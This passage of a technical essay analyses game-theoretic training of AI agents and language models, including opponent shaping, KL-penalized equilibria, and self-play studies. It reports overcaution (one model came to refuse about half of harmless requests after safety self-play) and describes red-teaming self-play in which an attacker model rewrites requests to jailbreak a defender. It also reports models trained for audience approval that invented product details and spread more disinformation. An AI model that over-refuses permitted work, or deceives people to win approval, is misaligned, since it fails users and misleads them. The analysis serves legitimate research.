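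A learner can also get the benefit of an opponent's response by anticipating how the opponent will learn. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method for this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), known as LOLA. An ordinary learner follows the gradient of its payoff with the opponent held fixed. A LOLA learner assumes that the opponent is about to take a gradient step of size η, and takes into account how its own behaviour affects that step. In the market example, its output moves in the direction

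∂U₁/∂q₁ + η (∂U₁/∂q₂)(∂²U₂/∂q₁∂q₂)

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second is the effect of the firm's output on the rival's next step, multiplied by the value of that step to the firm. These resemble the direct and indirect effects in the theorem, but here the learning rule includes the indirect effect, so the aim does not have to change.

With the market's payoffs, the direction is 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ + ηq₁. If η is 0.5 and the rival is an ordinary learner, the LOLA learner settles at an output of 6 and the rival at 3. The LOLA learner then behaves exactly like the fully spiteful firm and earns the same 18, although its rule uses the rival's profit only to predict what the rival will do. Two LOLA learners with this η settle at 4.8 each and earn 11.52 each, which is less than two ordinary learners earn.

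The same shaping rule that makes learners more aggressive in one game makes them more cooperative in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Foerster and colleagues found that two independent learners ended up defecting, while two LOLA learners mostly learned to cooperate by copying each other's last move. Copying gives a learning opponent a reason to cooperate too.

Later work has relaxed the assumption that a learner knows its opponent's learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2025), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues trained policies that can observe a long history of play, including signs of how the other agent is learning. These policies learned to cooperate in several social dilemmas, although each agent was rewarded only for its own payoff.

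*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trains sequence models, networks that process a history of observations, against a varied set of opponents. The models learn to adapt to an opponent within a single episode, without any change to their weights. This makes them vulnerable to extortion, in which an opponent makes cooperating just worthwhile enough that they accept a bad deal. When two such models train together, each has an incentive to pressure the other into cooperating, and they end up cooperating.

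The 2026 result matters for the conditions above because the opponents learn to adapt by training on varied opponents, without the designers building in a separate slow learner. But it supports the theorem's conclusion about aims only indirectly. In all three studies, agents trained on their own payoffs learned behaviour that makes others respond favourably. Nothing in their training required them to care about each other's payoffs, though an observer who saw only the cooperation might conclude that they did.

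### Commitments that help the wrong people

A visible commitment doesn't necessarily benefit the person who makes it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose AI agents to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for them. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Each person can see which AI the other uses, but not what the other wants. Selfish people care only about their own payoff. Conditional cooperators also value mutual cooperation, so they prefer to cooperate if the other side is likely enough to do the same.

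Their numerical illustration uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the example above, and gives conditional cooperators an extra benefit of 3 from mutual cooperation. Without AI, conditional cooperators can cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. With moral AI, some cooperation occurs whenever their share is above one sixth. If their share is one third, 60% of them choose the moral AI in equilibrium, and the average payoffs are as follows.

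| Person | AI | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | Moral | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | Unconstrained | 1.4 |
| Selfish | Unconstrained | 1.8 |

Conditional cooperators choose the moral AI despite its lower payoff because they value the mutual cooperation it brings. Selfish people exploit anyone who uses it. If preferences spread according to payoffs, the share of conditional cooperators falls from one third to one sixth, at which point everyone defects and nobody any longer uses the moral AI. Without the moral AI, everyone would have defected from the start and earned the same payoff of 1, so the share would have stayed at one third.

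Ao and Wu contrast their model with Hendrycks's argument that competition may favour AI systems with fewer moral constraints. In their model, the moral AI is attractive because of its constraint, and demand for it disappears because the people who value that constraint become rarer.

Two imperfections in the technology have opposite effects. If people notice the other person's AI only half the time, adoption stops when the cooperators' share falls to one third, so fewer of them disappear. If the moral AI lets its user defect, say, 10% of the time, adoption continues until the cooperators' share is about 15.5%. Letting people refuse to interact can remove the problem. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, so selfish people and conditional cooperators both earn 3. Other equilibria still favour selfish people.

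The model is purely theoretical, and its long-run prediction depends on preferences changing in line with payoffs while the available AI systems stay the same. That may be a poor description of how people's values change over a few years. The model still shows why a disposition needs more than visibility to spread. Much of the gain here goes to people who made no commitment, whereas in the market the firm that made the commitment collected the gain from its rival's response.

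### A different goal, or no goal

The theorem of Heifetz and colleagues is about selection between goals, and it assumes that every player maximises something. A trained policy need not maximise anything. In the market example, a program that always produces 6 earns the same 18 as the spiteful firm against a rival that adapts, so selection based on profit favours neither. The theorem therefore undermines the claim that selection must produce payoff-maximisers, but it doesn't show that selection produces systems with some other goal.

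A profit-seeker that anticipates its rival's response also produces 6. We would have to change the situation to find out which kind of system training has produced. One test raises the starting point of the price from 12 to 18. Another keeps it at 12 but fixes the rival's output at 3 and tells the system so.

| System | Output in training | Price starts at 18 | Rival fixed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
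| Subtracts the rival's profit from its own | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Always produces 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wants profit and anticipates the rival's response | 6 | 9 | 4.5 |

The first test separates the fixed habit from the two goals, and the second separates the two goals from each other. If training had included both situations, selection would have favoured the profit-seeker, which earns 20.25 against the fixed rival while the others earn 18. A spiteful learner gives up some profit, and it benefits only if its rival's response makes up for that loss. Training on a wider variety of situations therefore selects against fixed habits, as the selection argument for reward-seeking suggests, but it selects against a disposition like spite only if some opponents don't respond to it.

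The difference would matter to anyone who met the system after training and couldn't adapt to it. A profit-seeker facing the fixed rival would leave that rival with a profit of 13.5. The spiteful system would give up 2.25 of its own profit to reduce the rival's to 9.

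## What training against other models does to language models

Most of the agents described so far began with random behaviour and learned only from the game. A language model begins with habits learned from human text, and developers often penalise it during reinforcement learning for moving too far from those habits. If the outcome depends heavily on the starting model, the payoffs alone aren't enough to predict what training will produce.

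### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy π has moved from the starting model τ:

D(π‖τ) = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a)/τ(a)]

It is zero when the two are identical, and large if π often does things that τ almost never did. Each player maximises its payoff minus λ times this penalty, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The best response to an opponent who plays y is then

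π(a) ∝ τ(a) e^(u(a, y)/λ)

In words, the player takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of the actions that earn more.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the penalty leaves exactly one equilibrium. The formula gives each player a single best response to any opponent. We can also treat the penalised game as zero-sum by crediting each player with the other's penalty, which doesn't change any best response because neither player can influence the other's penalty. By the chain of inequalities used earlier for zero-sum games, if (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, then x and x′ are both best responses to y. There is only one best response, so x and x′ are the same policy, and by the same argument so are y and y′. *RSPO* (2025), a paper on aligning language models through self-play, proves existence and uniqueness for a wider family of penalties.

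This equilibrium depends on the starting model. Suppose both players in matching pennies start from a model that favours heads, or both from one that favours tails. Solving the two best-response equations together gives the following policies.

| Strength λ | Starting model plays heads | Matcher plays heads | Opponent plays heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 53% |
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 47% |
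| 0.1 | 80% | 54% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 46% | 53% |

When λ is 1, an opponent without the penalty could win 0.64 per round from either matcher, out of a possible 1. So training can converge to the only equilibrium of the penalised game and still produce a policy that is easy to beat in the original game. As in the xy game, weakening the penalty or repeatedly moving its reference point reduces this error. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that, for language models treated as players in a preference game, each move of the reference point brings the solution closer to an equilibrium of the original game.

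Some features of the starting model survive however weak the penalty is. If two actions always have the same payoff, the exponential factors in the formula are equal, so the ratio between their probabilities is the same as in the starting model. A language model can word the same move in many ways. At the penalised equilibrium, the payoffs affect which move it makes, but its wording, tone and any other habits that never affect who wins come from the starting model.

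In general-sum games, the penalised equilibrium may not be unique. In the coordination game, a weak penalty leaves both conventions as equilibria. Even a unique equilibrium isn't guaranteed to be reached in training. For two-player zero-sum games, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) proves that average policies approach the penalised equilibrium, and *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* proves that the latest policies do too. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) gives a guarantee for the latest policy when players learn from a fixed set of recorded games, but leaves language models to future work.

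### Self-play on small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and three-card Kuhn poker. One model played both sides and learned from the moves of both players, so the opponent learned as fast as the learner did. The model received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. There was no KL penalty, so only small updates and a short run of 400 steps kept the model near its starting point.

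They wanted to know whether playing games improves reasoning on other tasks. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
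| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two gained 2 points or less. Part of the larger gains may come from learning to reason at length and finish with an answer, which the other two could already do.

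Liu and colleagues also replaced the learning opponent with fixed ones. Training against random moves made performance collapse. Training against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite helped at first, but the gains were smaller than with self-play and soon levelled off. The model trained against Gemini raised its win rate against that opponent from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, while the self-play model won 51–52% of its games against a copy from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret the first result as exploitation of a fixed opponent and the second as continued learning. But a model that had become better at the game in general would also beat Gemini more often, and a model that had stopped improving would also win about 50% of its games against a recent copy.

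The benchmark scores are better evidence that self-play helped, though they don't show that the opponent had to learn. A model that loses every game to Gemini gets little information from the results, whereas a model playing a copy of itself always has a well-matched opponent. Training against a series of fixed opponents of increasing strength would separate the benefit of a well-matched opponent from the benefit of one that learns.

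The researchers measured playing strength by win rates, not by exploitability, which is how much a best response could win against the model. Kuhn poker has only twelve situations in which a player must decide, so sampling the model's choices in each would give a good estimate of its exploitability there. The benchmarks also don't test whether a model that learns to bluff at poker becomes more deceptive elsewhere. The nearest result comes from Truth and Deception, a game absent from training, where Qwen3-4B's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%, compared with 75.5% for an ordinary instruction-trained version of the model. A higher win rate could mean that the model misleads opponents more effectively or that it is harder to mislead.

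In many games one role has an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, so Liu and colleagues subtract the average result for each game and role before updating the model. Without this step, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. The subtraction mainly reduces the noise in the updates and barely affects their average direction. The games had the same payoffs and equilibria either way, so nobody could have predicted the collapse from the games alone.

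Later work makes the size of the benefit less certain. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with SPIRAL's official code and measured 45% on the AMC-23 competition problems, down from 50% before training. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. AMC-23 has only 40 problems, so the drop is two problems. The result fails to reproduce the large gain, but it is weak evidence that the training does harm. Feng and colleagues' own method reached 60%, but it also uses GPT-4 to score how abstract and coherent the model's reasoning is. The training therefore includes a fixed judge as well as a learning opponent, and the players' rewards no longer sum to zero.

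In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 26 new zero-sum games and expanded these and SPIRAL's three into 336 variants. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate Qwen3-32B playing against itself, which raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9. Imitating a stronger model therefore accounted for 17 of the 19.4 points gained, although self-play might have added more if it had come first. Imitating the larger model on SPIRAL's three games gave an average of 60.6, compared with 60.8 for the same amount of reasoning text unrelated to games, so at least for imitation, those three games were no better than the unrelated text.

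### One model as attacker and defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play directly to safety. In its system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender responds to it after seeing only the rewritten version. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labels whether the request and the response were harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful response or refuses a harmless request. Both roles update the same weights, so the opponent learns here too.

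The theoretical case rests on a simplified game. A harmful answer earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0, and a safe, helpful answer earns up to 1. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's. Liu and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. If some prompt produced a harmful answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would earn −1. But the defender could earn 0 by refusing everything, so its policy would not be a best response.

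"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, and Liu and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. The proof also treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed. If the defender samples its replies, the proof limits only its average payoff. It therefore doesn't rule out a defender that answers some prompt harmfully half the time and perfectly the other half, for an average of 0.

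The researchers penalised departures from the starting model with a strength of only 0.01. By the best-response formula, if a harmful answer earns a reward 1 lower than a refusal, a penalty this weak lets the odds of the harmful answer fall by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. A defender at the penalised equilibrium would therefore almost never give one. After training, Qwen2.5-14B still gave harmful answers to 37% of the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test, so training had stopped far from that equilibrium.

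These tests also used settings under which the model gives the same reply to a given prompt every time, so an attacker who found one successful prompt could repeat it and win every round. In the simplified game, a defender that fails on one prompt is therefore as exploitable as one that gives harmful answers to everything, which makes exploitability as crude a measure here as in chess. The share of attacks that succeed is more useful, and the table compares it for defenders trained on fixed prompts and defenders trained against a learning attacker. The researchers also trained both kinds of defender on the model's own earlier answers to harmless requests, to preserve its general ability.

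| Model | Test | Before training | Fixed prompts | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 25.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |

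Most of the improvement came without a learning attacker. Adding one helped most on WildJailbreak, which comes from the same collection as the training prompts, and gave no further improvement on HarmBench for two of the three models.

The comparison may also overstate how much the attacker's learning contributed. The researchers report that the defenders with fixed prompts were trained on the original requests, while the self-play defenders were also trained on rewritten ones. Training on disguised requests could by itself explain part of the difference. Training a defender on rewrites from an attacker that never learns would test this.

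Self-RedTeam provides clearer evidence about attackers. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This fits the theory of best responses, since a defender that learns makes each overused tactic less effective.

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained defenders against attack programs that adapt to the defender's replies. For Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for PAIR and from 76% to 66% for X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns. Separate models judged these answers, so the gains don't depend entirely on how WildGuard judges them. These tests give only a rough idea of how vulnerable a defender is, because the attack programs are general-purpose, and KataGo's weakness emerged only when researchers trained an attacker specifically against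 it.

### An audience that doesn't learn

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for approval. They asked Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

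The model had no opponent that learned, although the paper describes this as competition. The same model wrote both messages before it was updated, and the audience never changed. The experiment therefore tests what happens when one learner optimises for a fixed judge, which is closer to the single-agent setting than to self-play.

The next table gives results for the second method. The win rate is the share of choices the trained model won against its original version. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the sales messages for misrepresentation and the messages in the other two tasks for disinformation.

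| Task | Model | Win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more regular than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 percentage points with Llama raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation. Llama's increase was slightly larger, at 26.2%.

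Some of the relative increases also rest on few messages. Qwen's largest increase in misrepresentation, 57%, was from about 9 pitches to about 15 in a test set of 1,024 products. That version of Qwen won only 50.1% of choices against the original, so it became more misleading with almost no gain in sales. Qwen's social media disinformation rose more, from about 17 posts to about 49, and this rise came with the largest gain in approval. Llama gained approval on the same task while its disinformation fell.

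The rate of harmful text rose in nine of the ten combinations of model, task and type of harm that El and Zou summarise, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. The gain in persuasiveness also carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen messages would help show whether the increase in harmful text came from the audience's preferences or from fine-tuning alone.

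If the rivals and the audience were also learning, the trained model might make more false claims or fewer. In one of El and Zou's examples, the model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A rival rewarded for beating that pitch might learn to invent a better feature or, if it could reply, to point out the false claim, as in debate. Customers who found out that the case wasn't silicone might trust the next pitch less. The experiment's fixed audience never learns whether a claim was true, so it can't penalize the seller for inventing details.

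### The same training from different starting models

The results depended heavily on the starting model in all three projects. Self-play in SPIRAL helped the two Qwen base models far more than Llama, and social media training in El and Zou's experiment raised Qwen's rate of disinformation but lowered Llama's.

Self-RedTeam provides another example, from a version in which neither role reasons privately before answering and the model gets no extra training on harmless requests. After training, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 94.8% of harmless requests worded to look suspicious, down from 99.2%, but Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 98.4% to 52.8%. Llama had learned to refuse far too often, even though the game penalises refusing harmless requests and both models trained under the same rules and rewards.

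A penalty can't explain these differences, since SPIRAL had none and Self-RedTeam's was very weak. Short training is a more likely explanation. A few hundred updates mostly strengthen responses that the starting model already produces fairly often, so when two models start with different habits, training selects from different responses. The trained models had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training much larger models for longer might reduce the starting model's influence, or it might have more existing habits to strengthen.

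Repeating the training from the same starting model would show how much the results vary for other reasons. Self-RedTeam's training curves average three runs, which indicates how much the scores differ but not whether each run found the same attacks. Researchers could pair the attacker from one run with the defender from another, as they do with Hanabi agents. Even if the runs agreed closely, the reason might be the shared starting model more than the game, as with pricing agents built on the same language model.

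Scores and rates of harmful text also don't show what the models are aiming for. The seller that invented the silicone case might have been trying to win approval, or it might have picked up a habit of adding concrete details. A model that seeks approval should stop inventing details once it learns that a new audience checks every claim and rejects pitches with false ones, while a model with the habit should carry on. Højmark and colleagues' method of changing what a model believes about its grader could be adapted to test this by changing what the model believes about its customers.
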